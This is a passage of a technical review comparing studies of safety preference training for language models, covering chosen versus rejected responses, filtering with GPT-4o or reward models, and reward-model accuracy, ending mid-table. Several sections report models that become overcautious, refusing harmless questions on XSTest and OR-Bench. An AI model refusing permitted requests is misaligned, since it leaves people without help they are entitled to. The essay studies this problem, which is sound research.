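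Pan and colleagues tested this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that scored 12.7 on AlpacaEval 2 before preference training. With prompts from the public dataset UltraFeedback, the model scored 37.6 after DPO with fresh rejected responses and 35.8 after plain fine-tuning on the same chosen responses. With a smaller dataset, Open Assistant 2, the scores were 19.0 and 18.7.

Better chosen responses usually also widen the gap in reward between the chosen and rejected responses, and that wider gap could explain the improvement. To test this, the researchers kept the chosen responses the same and swapped the rejected ones. Narrowing the average gap from 3.54 to 1.92 lowered the AlpacaEval score only from 33.0 to 31.6. In a second set of pairs, widening it from 1.34 to 4.51 raised the score from 28.4 to 29.2. When they kept the gap roughly constant and improved the chosen responses, the score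 rose by 7.1 to 8.7 points.

This is good evidence that the quality of the chosen response matters more than its contrast with the rejected one, at least for conversation. The effect on other skills was smaller. On Open Assistant 2, every version of DPO made the model worse at following precise instructions. The score fell from 74.3 to 66.5 with low-quality chosen responses, but only to 72.3 with the best ones.

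The positives in many existing datasets could be improved. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, scored five public preference datasets with an independent reward model. In four of them, the model agreed with the "chosen" label for only 70–80% of pairs. They then built a mixture from all five, keeping pairs with good prompts and a consistent preference. The mixture was 30% smaller than the best single dataset, and models trained on it did better on key benchmarks. Filtering by prompt quality or reward alone was not enough.

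### Filtering with a reward model

The filter doesn't have to be a stronger model. *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2024) uses a reward model trained on the same preference data as the language model. At the start of each pass through the data, the language model writes a new response to every prompt. If the reward model scores the new response above the chosen one, the method permanently drops the pair as no longer worth learning from. As the language model improves, a chosen response therefore needs a higher score to stay in the data.

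One argument for concentrating on the chosen response is that errors there do more harm. Training makes the chosen response more likely, so if that response is bad, less probability is left for good answers, because probabilities add up to one. When a good response is rejected by mistake, training makes it less likely, but the model still has many other good answers to give.

Morimura and colleagues tested filtered DPO on small Pythia models. In one experiment, the chosen response was the best of 16 in half of the pairs and the better of two in the other half. Filtered DPO on this mixture did about as well as ordinary DPO on only best-of-16 pairs.

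They also used Anthropic's HH data, which has separate sets for helpfulness and harmlessness. A quarter of the responses were the originals, and the model wrote the rest. On the harmlessness set, GPT-4o picked the trained model's answers over the starting model's 89.1% of the time after ordinary DPO and 94.4% after filtered DPO. On the helpfulness set, the rates were 54.3% and 62.8%.

Both methods started from the same pairs, which makes this a fairer test of filtering than the one on Phi-3-mini. The reward models had at most 160 million parameters, while the language models had up to 2.8 billion, and in one comparison smaller reward models gave better results than larger ones. Some of the benefit of filtering therefore comes from just removing the worst positives, and a weak judge can find many of those. But unlike D2O, the method throws away the rejected response along with the chosen one,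 even if the rejected response was a useful example of harm.

### Judging answers against a written policy

Harmlessness is hard to judge without knowing the developer's rules. A request for a crime story may be fine under one policy and forbidden under another. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment*, published in December 2024, describes a method that includes the policy in training.

The method applies to reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI first trains such a model to be helpful, without safety data. It then puts the relevant part of its safety policy in the system prompt and collects the model's reasoning and answers. Before fine-tuning on these examples, OpenAI removes the policy text, so the model has to learn to recall the rules. Duan and colleagues used their moral instructions in the same way.

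After the examples are written and before training, another model selects the best pieces of reasoning for the new dataset, according to a summary by the writer Scott Alexander that lennxa quotes in *Deliberate Alignment*. In *Deliberative alignment*, BlueDot Impact explains that a judge model also scores responses against the policy later, during reinforcement learning, and that those scores serve as the reward.

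The judge doesn't need to be much more capable than the model in training, since its main advantage is access to the policy. OpenAI's models became better at following the policy and resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into breaking its rules. But OpenAI keeps the training data private, so outsiders can't count the examples that passed the filter or separate the filter's effect from that of reinforcement learning.

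Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *STAR-1*, built a public dataset on the same principle and reported what happened at each step:

1. They gathered 529,816 harmful prompts from 18 sources and removed duplicates, which left 40,961.
2. GPT-4o sorted the prompts into eight categories of harm, each with its own written policy.
3. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, read the policy and wrote a chain of thought and an answer for each prompt.
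4. GPT-4o scored each example from 0 to 10 on whether it was safe, whether it applied the relevant rules, and whether the reasoning made sense. Only 2,368 examples, about 6%, got full marks on all three.
5. To keep the set varied, the researchers removed examples from overrepresented categories and sources until 1,000 remained.

They then fine-tuned five smaller reasoning models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on these 1,000 examples. The average share of safe responses on four benchmarks rose from 54% to 94%. The smallest model gained 54.5 percentage points and the largest, which was safer to begin with, gained 27.7. Scores on reasoning tests fell by an average of 1.1 points.

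Wang and colleagues used no rejected responses, so positives alone can make an unsafe model much safer.

The researchers also trained two of the models on 1,000 lower-scoring examples to test whether high scores mattered. The smallest model then gave safe answers 76.0% of the time, compared with 90.3% after training on the top examples. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 83.9% and 93.3%. Strict selection helped, but the lower-scoring examples still produced at least about three quarters of the improvement that the top examples gave over the untrained models. When the researchers removed the written reasoning from the examples and left only the final answers, the smallest model's safety rate dropped to 54.1%.

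The models also became too cautious. XSTest is a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as "What is fraud?". Two of the trained models answered only 68.9% of its questions on average. The original 1,000 prompts were all harmful, so even a perfect judge of safety could not have selected examples of answering harmless questions from them. The researchers then had GPT-4o write harmless prompts that resembled the harmful ones, and added up to 915 with answers from DeepSeek-R1. The models now answered 78.1% of the XSTest questions, but their safety rate fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

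### Selecting answers that don't refuse

In *POROver*, Karaman, Zabir and colleagues (2024) tackled excessive caution directly. They began with a 7-billion-parameter Phi-3 model they had already trained for safety on answers by GPT-4o. It refused 45.2% of the harmless but alarming-sounding prompts in the OR-Bench benchmark.

Most of the preference pairs came from 2,013 similar prompts that the model had wrongly refused. Each refusal became the rejected response. GPT-4o wrote eight alternatives, GPT-4 Turbo removed any that also refused, and a reward model called ArmoRM picked the most helpful of the rest.

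The researchers added some harmful prompts to keep the model from becoming too compliant. Meta's safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, scored eight GPT-4o answers to each of 20,000 prompts. They kept a prompt only if the classifier rated one answer almost certainly safe and another almost certainly unsafe. Just 166 prompts met this condition, which brought the total to 2,179 pairs.

After DPO on these pairs, wrongful refusals on OR-Bench fell from 45.2% to 15.0%. The share of safe answers to its harmful prompts fell from 98.5% to 97.9%, or about four answers out of 655. General ability didn't change. On XSTest, the share of harmless questions answered rose only from 92.8% to 94.0%. There was less room to improve on XSTest, and training on prompts from the same collection as the OR-Bench test probably helped the OR-Bench result. Llama Guard 2 both selected the harmful-prompt pairs and judged the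 final safety score, so any systematic error it makes would affect both.

An earlier stage of the work gives some idea of what selection added. Karaman and colleagues fine-tuned the original Phi-3 model on ordinary prompts with answers from different sources and then tested it on OR-Bench:

| Answers used for fine-tuning | Safe on harmful prompts | Answered harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 55.4% | 98.0% |
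| GPT-4o, random choice from eight | 91.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4o, most helpful of eight | 92.2% | 84.3% |

Almost all of the safety gain came from switching to GPT-4o as the writer. Picking the most helpful answer instead of a random one added less than a point of safety, but it recovered about four points of the lost willingness to answer. Duan and colleagues found the same pattern on Phi-3-mini, where selecting positives improved helpfulness more than safety.

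### The apparent conflict with the case for negatives

Duan and colleagues conclude that human negatives matter more, while Pan and colleagues conclude that chosen responses do. These two studies and the others all differ in which parts of the data they changed and what they measured.

| Study | Positives | Rejected responses | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues, Phi-3-mini | Self-generated, with checked ones added | Human-labelled, unchanged | Harmfulness and helpfulness on mostly harmful prompts |
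| Pan and colleagues | Varied from low quality to best | Fixed in some runs, varied in others | General conversation |
| Morimura and colleagues | Worst ones removed | Removed along with them | Preference over the starting model |
| Wang and colleagues | Top-scoring answers by DeepSeek-R1 | None | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
| Karaman and colleagues | GPT-4o answers that don't refuse | Mostly the model's own refusals | Wrongful refusals |

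Some of the conflict arises because the studies measure different things. Negatives could matter most for harm while positives matter most for conversation. The studies also use "negative" differently. In D2O it is a harmful answer, but in most of the POROver pairs it is a safe but unhelpful refusal.

The theory suggests that when one side of the pair consists of the model's own fresh, unselected samples, the training updates from that side roughly cancel and the model learns from the other side. In Pan and colleagues' theorem, the chosen responses come from outside and the rejected ones from the model, so the model learns from the chosen responses. D2O reverses this, with negatives from outside and positives from the model. The theory would explain why each group found that the side with outside information mattered most. It would also explain why D2O improved when its positives carried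 some outside information, first from the moral instructions and then from GPT-4o's check.

The results also depend on how unsafe the model is before training. On Alpaca, D2O reduced harmfulness much further than fine-tuning on self-generated positives alone. On Phi-3-mini it did slightly worse than fine-tuning, so the negatives brought no visible benefit. The reasoning models in STAR-1 showed plenty of unsafe behaviour at first, and well-chosen positives removed most of it. Phi-3-mini had so little measurable harm left to remove that the small change in harmfulness after GPT-4o's check is weak evidence that filtered positives do little for safety. A better test would add the same checked answers to D2O on a model as unsafe as Alpaca.

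## The view that a model learns safety best from its own responses

In several of the studies above, GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1 wrote the positive examples. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), who are not the team behind STAR-1, found in *More is Less* that this can make safety training with DPO much less effective. Models trained on GPT-4o's answers gave harmful replies nearly four times as often as models trained only on their own.

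### Seven ways to build a pair

The experiment used six models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 50,000 general examples and 50,000 from PKU-SafeRLHF. They then built preference pairs for 10,000 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts in seven ways and ran DPO on each set.

Three of the seven sets label responses by source alone. The model's own response is always rejected, and the chosen one comes from GPT-4o, a larger open model, or the responses annotators preferred in the dataset, depending on the set. In another three, a reward model scores a pool of responses, and the highest-scoring response is chosen and the lowest-scoring one rejected. Depending on the set, the pool contains the model's own responses, those of six models of similar size, or those of eleven models including GPT-4o. The last set keeps the dataset's human-labelled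 pairs.

For the test, each model answered the first 100 prompts of AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The researchers also report a cruder measure, keyword matching, which counts an attack as successful unless the answer contains a stock refusal phrase. These are the attack success rates, where lower is safer:

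| Chosen response | Rejected response | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Qwen2.5-7B | Average of all six | Average by keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-chosen | Model's own | 64% | 56% | 68% | 57% | 86% |
| GPT-4o's | Model's own | 56% | 52% | 66% | 54% | 77% |
| Larger open model's | Model's own | 50% | 62% | 68% | 55% | 85% |
| Best from six models | Worst from six models | 26% | 17% | 40% | 28% | 63% |
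| Best from eleven models | Worst from eleven models | 30% | 5% | 39% | 22% | 36% |
| Human-chosen | Human-rejected | 27% | 25% | 41% | 26% | 74% |
| Model's own best | Model's own worst | 16% | 3% | 29% | 14% | 54% |

Each of the six models had the lowest rate when trained on its own responses, as judged by GPT-4o. The researchers report the same pattern with prompts from Anthropic's HH data.

Keyword matching gives a different winner, the pool of eleven models, which matches or beats the model's own responses on every model. On Mistral-7B-v0.3 trained on its own responses, GPT-4o counted 3% of attacks as successful and keyword matching counted 68%. GPT-4o is probably closer to the truth, because simple checks miss refusals phrased in unusual words. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) read six answers that their automatic check had not recognised as refusals and found that four were refusals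 (*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*). But Wang, Chen and colleagues report no human check of GPT-4o's scores. Their sample is also small, and with 100 prompts a rate of 30% has a margin of error of about nine points either way.

On average, the three sets labelled by source alone were the worst on both measures. That finding is fairly secure, but the advantage of a model's own responses over a well-judged pool is much less certain.

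The results don't include the models' attack success rates before DPO, so it isn't clear whether GPT-4o's answers made the models less safe or just failed to make them safer. The researchers also didn't test for over-refusal, so the safest models may have been the most reluctant to answer harmless questions.

### How style could stand in for safety

Wang, Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to the difference between the two models that produce the responses. If GPT-4o wrote every chosen response and a small model wrote every rejected one, the small model can distinguish them by style and achieve a low DPO loss without learning anything about safety. DPO then gives these well-separated pairs very little weight.

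The loss curves fit this account. The loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps when GPT-4o's answers were the positives, but it stayed fairly high and fell slowly when the model's own responses were used as both positives and negatives.

The researchers also trained a simple linear classifier to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. It separated the GPT-4o pairs almost perfectly, but its scores for chosen and rejected responses overlapped on the self-generated pairs. Across all the models and datasets, attack success was lowest where the classifier did moderately well. The researchers suggest that pairs which are very hard to separate provide a safety signal that is too weak or inconsistent.

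This test can't distinguish style from substance, though. A refusal and hacking instructions are also easy to tell apart, and developers want the model to learn that difference.

The human-chosen responses provide better evidence, because they appear in two rows of the table. Pairing them with the responses that annotators had rejected brought Llama-3.1-8B to 27%, while pairing them with the model's own responses left it at 64%. The positives were the same in both cases, so the negatives must account for the difference. Similar models wrote both the chosen and the rejected responses in the dataset, so the model being trained has little difference in style to exploit.

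That gap may have another cause. Annotators had compared the two responses in each of the dataset's pairs, but nobody had compared the human-chosen response with the model's own. Duan and colleagues found that many human-chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF are harmful, so the model's own "rejected" response may sometimes have been the safer one. This explanation is less likely for the GPT-4o pairs, since GPT-4o presumably refused most of the requests.

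To find out which surface feature was to blame, Wang, Chen and colleagues removed three of them in turn from the pairs that set human-chosen responses against the model's own:

- **Length.** The model's own responses were much longer, so the researchers matched the averages. Attack success went from 51% to 49%.
- **Format.** They deleted stray markers, speaker labels and list symbols, and the rate rose to 60%.
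- **Relevance.** GPT-4 rated how closely each response addressed its prompt, and the researchers kept only pairs with equal ratings. The rate was 53%.

None of the three controls solved the problem. The researchers conclude that more complex features are responsible, which leaves the style explanation plausible but unproven. They tried the controls one at a time and on only one kind of pair, not on the GPT-4o pairs. The starting rate of 51% matches only Llama-2-7B's.

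### A test outside safety

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, put the style explanation into mathematical form. Suppose one fixed model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one. Take any surface feature, such as bullet points, and guess which response is the chosen one from that feature alone. The guess is right with probability

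$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert$$

where *p*_c and *p*_r are the shares of the two writers' responses that have the feature. If the first model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the second in 30%, bullet points alone identify the chosen response 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two writers doesn't help, because the gap stays the same.

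With many writers and a judge that selects only for quality, the gap can average out to zero, but only if the feature is unrelated to quality. That is doubtful in safety data. For example, apologies are a matter of style, but refusals contain more of them than harmful answers do.

Curci and colleagues tested this on instruction following, mathematics and coding. A 1-billion-parameter model gained 4.8 points on average when trained on responses that many models wrote and a judge rated, and lost 0.1 points when a fixed pair of models wrote the data. For two such pairs, a classifier that saw only formatting could pick out the chosen response to mathematics questions, scoring 83% and 100%, where chance is 50%. For three of the four models tested, training on responses from nine models without a judge gave better results than the average single pair, but the results stayed well below those from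 judged data.

These results support the proposed mechanism and cast doubt on the claim in *More is Less* that the problem is specific to safety. Wang, Chen and colleagues based that claim on separate models, trained on general prompts and tested on five benchmarks of knowledge and common sense. Average scores varied little with the training data, ranging from 56% to 58% for Llama-3.1-8B and staying at 63% for Qwen2.5-7B. Preference training may have little effect on such benchmarks. The averages can also hide changes on individual benchmarks. Mistral-7B-v0.3 scored 37% on MMLU with GPT-4o's answers as positives, compared with 47% with the original dataset, but a gain on TruthfulQA offset the loss.

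### Writing positives and selecting them

In the *More is Less* experiment, GPT-4o wrote positive examples but did not select them. The three worst sets had no check that the chosen response was better than the rejected one. For the best set, a reward model picked from the model's own responses. *More is Less* is therefore evidence against using another model's responses in DPO, and if anything it favours filtering. Using GPT-4o to check Phi-3-mini's own answers is closer to how the best set was made than to how the worst ones were.

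The table doesn't show how much of the failure came from using another model's responses and how much from not checking them with a reward model. Moving from GPT-4o's answers to the pool of eleven models cut the average attack success rate from 54% to 22%, but it added both responses from other models and a reward model. Wang, Chen and colleagues describe a version that would have separated the two effects, in which a reward model picks the best and worst from GPT-4o's and the model's own responses, but their results have no row for it.

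Positive examples written by another model have improved safety in other studies. The gains in STAR-1 and in Karaman and colleagues' first experiments came from plain fine-tuning, which uses no rejected responses, so the model couldn't succeed just by learning to tell two writers apart. Karaman and colleagues later ran DPO with GPT-4o's answers as the preferred responses and the model's own refusals as the rejected ones, but they had filtered GPT-4o's answers first, and the model was already safe.

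Pan and colleagues' theorem linking DPO to fine-tuning also seems to imply that GPT-4o's answers should work, but it assumes that the model generates new negative examples throughout training. Wang, Chen and colleagues made three passes over a fixed set of examples, so a model could move away from its old responses without getting any closer to GPT-4o's.

The same shortcut could affect D2O. Models much like Alpaca wrote D2O's negatives, so style should reveal little when Alpaca is the model being trained. Phi-3-mini writes quite differently, which might be another reason why D2O improved its safety so little.

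### Why a model's own refusals may be easier to learn

A response from another writer may also be one that the model would almost never produce. Researchers measure this with perplexity, which is high when the model assigns a text a low probability. The *Index SLM Technical Report* rejects human-written refusals because of their high perplexity, and reports that training on them made the model refuse too much and forget other skills. In its example, a request for a computer virus, the human-written refusal is a short apology, while the model's own refusal explains the harm and suggests ways to protect a computer. The report gives no figures for this comparison. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* makes a similar criticism of safety data prepared without regard to how a model naturally writes.

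Training a model on its own responses can still fail. Menezes and colleagues ran DPO on a 1.7-billion-parameter Portuguese model, with its own refusals as positives and its own harmful answers as negatives. By the end, it ranked almost every training pair correctly, yet it refused none of 16 new harmful requests. The average implicit reward of the refusals had risen by 0.85, which at a β of 0.1 means they had typically become about 5,000 times more likely. A long response can start out so improbable that even that increase makes no visible difference. A later version of the model, fine-tuned directly on refusals, answered 97.2% of 218 harmful prompts safely. The DPO dataset was small, so the failure may not occur in larger runs.

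### Later tests on reasoning models

In the closest follow-up, *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) used fine-tuning instead of DPO. They gave a reasoning model harmful prompts, told it that the prompts were harmful and that it should refuse, and kept the reasoning and answers that Meta's safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, rated safe. They then trained the model on these examples without the instruction to refuse, along with its own answers to harmless prompts.

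ThinkSafe compares its results with those from training on data written by larger models. Its score averages three harmful-response rates and one rate of wrongful refusals, so lower is better. For Qwen3-8B, the score was 19.6% before training, 29.4% after training on SafeChain (a dataset written by a larger DeepSeek model), 15.4% after STAR-1 and 4.5% after ThinkSafe. ThinkSafe was safest on six of the seven models, and STAR-1 was safest on the other, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

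Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, reran the comparison on five models. They added a method of their own, OPSA, in which the model writes new responses throughout training and a frozen copy of it, instructed to be safe, corrects its predictions word by word. OPSA needs no stored positives and no filter. These are the averages over the five models:

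| Training | Harmful answers | Wrongful refusals | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 1% | 68 |
| SafeChain, written by a larger model | 41% | 2% | 64 |
| ThinkSafe, written by the model itself | 17% | 10% | 65 |
| OPSA, written during training | 12% | 7% | 68 |

Training on the model's own responses reduced harm far more than training on the larger model's, but it also produced about six times as many wrongful refusals. Both effects could come from the instruction to refuse, which Lee and colleagues used for their own data. As far as either paper describes, SafeChain did not use one.

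A smaller experiment by Lee and colleagues avoids this problem by giving both models the refusal instruction when they generate responses. They trained a small DeepSeek model on responses by Qwen3-1.7B, and Qwen3-1.7B on responses by the DeepSeek model. The DeepSeek model's safety score improved by 14.3 points with Qwen's responses, compared with 8.0 points with its own. But both models got worse at reasoning when trained on the other's responses, and Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points.

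Their theory supports the same conclusion. Of all the responses to a prompt that pass a given filter, the model's own require the smallest change to the model, as measured by KL divergence. This is a good reason to expect the model to keep its other skills, but it doesn't imply that the model will become safer. Using a more capable teacher to write the responses doesn't guarantee a safer student either, since *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that the safety gap between teacher and student doesn't strictly follow the teacher's capability.

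Lee and colleagues also tried filtering without the instruction to refuse. They had the model write five ordinary responses to each prompt and kept the prompt only if all five were safe. After training on this data, Qwen3-8B scored 21.3%, slightly worse than before. A prompt that the model answers safely 80% of the time passes this filter about a third of the time, while one that it answers safely 20% of the time passes about once in 3,000. The filter therefore kept mostly prompts that the model already handled well. Requiring only one safe response would have kept more of the difficult prompts, but Lee and colleagues did not test this.

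## Whether the filter caused the reported gains

Adding checked answers to D2O raised Phi-3-mini's helpfulness score by 2.94 points, and the other three scores improved too. Duan and colleagues credit the quality of the new positives, and they may well be right. But that quality may not have come from GPT-4o's check, because Phi-3-mini had corrected the answers before GPT-4o examined them.

### Two changes in one run

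Self-correction alone could produce the reported pattern. A model that revises a curt refusal may add a reason or suggest a safer alternative, which would raise helpfulness and leave harmfulness about the same. Separating the effects of self-correction and the filter takes four runs, using ordinary or corrected answers, each with or without the filter. Duan and colleagues report only two of these runs, one with unfiltered ordinary answers and one with filtered corrected answers.

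The possible contribution of the check depends on how many answers GPT-4o rejected. For any measure of quality,

$$\text{gain from filtering} = \text{share rejected} \times (\text{average of accepted} - \text{average of rejected})$$

where the gain is how far the accepted answers exceed the whole pool on average. If GPT-4o rejected 5% of the answers and these were four points worse than the rest, filtering raised the average by only 0.2 points. If it rejected 80%, the same gap would give 3.2 points. The team behind STAR-1 reported that only about 6% of its examples got full marks from GPT-4o. Duan and colleagues give no such figure, so the check could have done almost nothing or almost everything.

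The published paper prints all eleven moral instructions and the full prompt that GPT-4 used to compare models. For the filtered run, it omits:

- the prompt that GPT-4o received, which would show whether it judged safety, usefulness or both
- the acceptance rule, such as a minimum score or a simple yes or no
- the instructions Phi-3-mini followed when it corrected itself
- the number of answers kept
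- any repeated runs
- the GPT-4 win rate and the MMLU score, both of which the paper gives for the other trained versions of Phi-3-mini
- any human ratings, since the two students rated only models based on Alpaca

Chance is unlikely to explain the gain in helpfulness, even though there were no repeated runs. Three of the D2O runs on Alpaca were nearly repeats, differing only in how often, if at all, the model wrote new samples during training. Across these three, harmfulness varied by 0.07 points, helpfulness by 0.24 and the first general reward by 0.02. On Phi-3-mini, the checked answers changed these scores by 0.22, 2.94 and 0.31. Phi-3-mini may vary more from run to run than Alpaca, but probably not by enough to produce a gain of 2.94.

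### What Phi-3-mini gained without GPT-4o

The other Phi-3-mini runs show roughly what was possible without a stronger model. This table shows the improvement over the untrained model, where a fall in harmfulness counts as an improvement.

| Score | Untrained Phi-3-mini | Fine-tuning on self-generated positives | D2O | D2O with checked answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | −14.93 | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
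| Helpfulness | −4.02 | 3.22 | 1.86 | 4.80 |
| General reward 1 | −0.24 | 0.05 | −0.14 | 0.17 |
| General reward 2 | 2.37 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.30 |

Plain fine-tuning reduced harmfulness more than the filtered run did. It also achieved 67% of the filtered run's total gain in helpfulness, and 29% and 73% of that run's total gains on the two general rewards.

D2O without the added positives lowered the first general reward by 0.14 points. Adding the checked answers raised this score by 0.31 points, but 0.14 of that only made up for the loss.

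Fine-tuning isn't a proper control for the filter because it used a different loss, no negatives, a much higher learning rate and three passes through the data instead of one. But it shows that Phi-3-mini could get most of the helpfulness gain from its own unchecked answers. Fine-tuning cut Alpaca's MMLU score by more than eleven points, which was a good reason to prefer D2O, but it cut Phi-3-mini's score by only 0.19 points.

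Fine-tuning on human-labelled positives with the same settings raised harmfulness to 0.96, so the choice of positives clearly matters. But neither this run nor the one with self-generated positives used GPT-4o's check. Training on Phi-3-mini's own unchecked answers produced the lowest harmfulness score in the table, which would be unlikely if many of those answers had been harmful. This suggests that GPT-4o had few harmful answers to remove.

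### What the four scores measure

All four scores are unbounded outputs of reward models. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the scores hard to compare, so they also give percentage changes. But these are misleading, because they depend on where the scale's zero happens to fall. D2O's change in helpfulness on Phi-3-mini, from −4.02 to −2.16, is reported as a 46% improvement. If ten points were added to every score, no preference would change, but the same gain would be 31%.

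Reward models also score on different scales. The second general reward model is ArmoRM, which Karaman and colleagues used to pick helpful answers. *reward-lens* (2026), which introduces software for examining reward models, compares ArmoRM with another reward model, Skywork. The scores for the better and worse response in a pair typically differed by 4 to 10 points with Skywork and by 0.02 to 0.10 with ArmoRM. The checked answers raised Duan and colleagues' ArmoRM score by 0.14, which would be a large gap on the ArmoRM scale, but Duan and colleagues don't say whether they rescaled the scores.

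Duan and colleagues report modest accuracies for the harmfulness and helpfulness models (about 70% and 74%), and 75.54% for the first general reward model, which comes from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project. The 75.54% is an average of four test results on the model's card, *Reward model trained from human feedback*, and is inflated by a result of 99.88% on synthetic data. The other three results average 67%.

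An average score can still be useful when accuracy is about 70%, because random errors mostly cancel over 1,582 test prompts, though systematic errors don't. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), an independent test, gives some idea of where the systematic errors might lie. It tested more than 80 reward models, including all four used here, on pairs of responses in which one was verified to be better, so guessing would score 50%.

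| Reward model | Used for | All categories | Safety | Hard chat questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver cost model | Harmfulness | 59.8% | 81.8% | 42.3% |
| Beaver reward model | Helpfulness | 45.4% | 29.4% | 28.7% |
| OpenAssistant | General reward 1 | 54.3% | 75.1% | 22.8% |
| ArmoRM | General reward 2 | 89.0% | 92.2% | 76.8% |

The two Beaver models' overall figures are unfairly low because they include mathematics and code. In 250 of the 740 safety pairs, the better response answers a harmless question, and in the other 490 it refuses a dangerous or offensive one. A model that always preferred an answer to a refusal would therefore score 34% on safety. The helpfulness model scored 29.4% because it behaves much like that, so the score it gives Phi-3-mini is a poor guide to whether Phi-3-mini became more useful in a way that a developer would want.

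The hard chat questions are a bigger concern. Many of them pair the better response with one that looks good but answers the wrong question. The helpfulness model and the OpenAssistant model scored the worse response higher more than 70% of the time, which suggests that polish can affect their scores more than substance does.

Like the cost model, the helpfulness model was trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, so its training data overlaps with D2O's. Duan and colleagues present OpenAssistant's model as an out-of-domain test, although they state that its training data included the Beaver dataset. Their account of the training data seems to be mistaken, because OpenAssistant's *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2* (2023) lists four training datasets, none from the Beaver project. ArmoRM's independence is harder to assess. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*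 (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes training it on ratings from eight datasets and preference pairs from ten, so some overlap is possible.

No human rated Phi-3-mini's answers. GPT-4o selected the positive examples and reward models scored the results, so any preference these models have in common could show up as a gain even if people don't share it. Length is an obvious candidate, since reward models often give longer answers higher scores, and Duan and colleagues don't report answer lengths for these runs.

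### A second judge with a different result

The choice of judge can change a finding about helpfulness. Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, studied models whose answers pass through a safety classifier, which replaces any answer it flags with a refusal. They trained four models to write answers that the classifier could label with confidence. In one version, the reward was

$$\text{reward} = \lvert t - 0.5 \rvert$$

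where *t* is the classifier's probability that the answer is unsafe. An answer on the borderline earns nothing, while a clearly safe or clearly unsafe one earns up to 0.5.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored helpfulness from 1 to 4 and harmfulness from 0 to 3. Ball and Haupt then repeated the evaluation with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. These are the changes from before training to after:

| Model | Helpfulness, GPT-4.1 | Helpfulness, Gemini | Harmfulness, GPT-4.1 | Harmfulness, Gemini |
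|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −0.73 | −0.84 | −0.25 | −0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.03 | −0.24 | −0.17 | −0.39 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.04 | −0.20 | −0.05 | −0.24 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +0.04 | +0.15 | −0.09 | −0.04 |

Harmfulness fell for all four models under both judges. By GPT-4.1's scores, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B became safer without becoming less helpful. By Gemini's scores, both became significantly less helpful. The smallest model lost helpfulness under both judges, and the largest did well under both. The judges' disagreement can't be due to Ball and Haupt training each model only once, because both judges scored the same trained models.

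This case matters because Duan and colleagues' filter mainly improved helpfulness, the measure that was sensitive to the choice of judge here. But the changes under GPT-4.1 for the two middle models were tiny, so a small difference was enough to reverse them. A gain of 2.94 points may be harder to reverse.

Ball and Haupt also ran the kind of control that is missing for GPT-4o's filter. Their full method combines a classifier term with a reward model's score, and the control trains on the score alone. On Qwen2.5-7B, the full method reduced harmfulness from 0.19 to 0.04, but the control reduced it to 0.03, so the classifier term added nothing. On Gemma-2-9B, the full method reached 0.04 and the control 0.11, so the term did help. Comparing the full method only with the untrained models would have made it look successful in both cases.

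### Agreement among the reward models

Four reward models with different training and designs all gave the filtered run a better score than plain D2O. This is some evidence for the filter, because the four don't always agree. When Phi-3-mini was trained on human-labelled positives, its helpfulness score rose but the other three scores got worse.

ArmoRM's agreement is the most valuable because it was by far the most accurate of the four on RewardBench, and because Wang, Xiong and colleagues, who developed it, tried to remove its preference for length. They found that scores on most of its 19 rating scales rose with verbosity, so they subtracted a penalty from each score until its correlation with verbosity was zero on UltraFeedback. This makes it harder to attribute ArmoRM's higher score to longer answers, although the correction may work less well on safety prompts.

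Agreement among the four models that scored the answers supports the claim that the answers improved, but not that the filter caused the improvement. All four scored the same run, so they would have agreed just as well if self-correction had produced the whole improvement. They also all gave Phi-3-mini a better score after it was fine-tuned on its own unchecked answers.

Another judge might also disagree with the reward models. Duan and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini with SimPO, a variant of DPO, and all four reward scores got worse. Yet when GPT-4 compared each trained version with the untrained model, SimPO had the highest win rate, at 6.83%, against 6.51% for fine-tuning on self-generated positives and 4.93% for D2O. These rates are all low, possibly because of ties, and the differences are small, but they give no sign that GPT-4 would have confirmed the reward models' ranking. The filtered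 run has no GPT-4 win rate.

### An experiment that would isolate the filter

A better experiment would start from one pool of answers. Phi-3-mini would write and correct several answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o would check them all against published criteria. D2O would then train separate copies of the model with the same settings, adding an equal number of positives from one of four sets:

- **Unfiltered:** corrected answers drawn at random from the whole pool.
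- **Random subset:** for each answer that GPT-4o accepted, a random corrected answer to the same prompt.
- **AI-filtered:** the answers that GPT-4o accepted.
- **Human-filtered:** answers that people accepted using the same criteria, for the same prompts as far as possible.

Each comparison would isolate one cause:

| Comparison | What it would measure |
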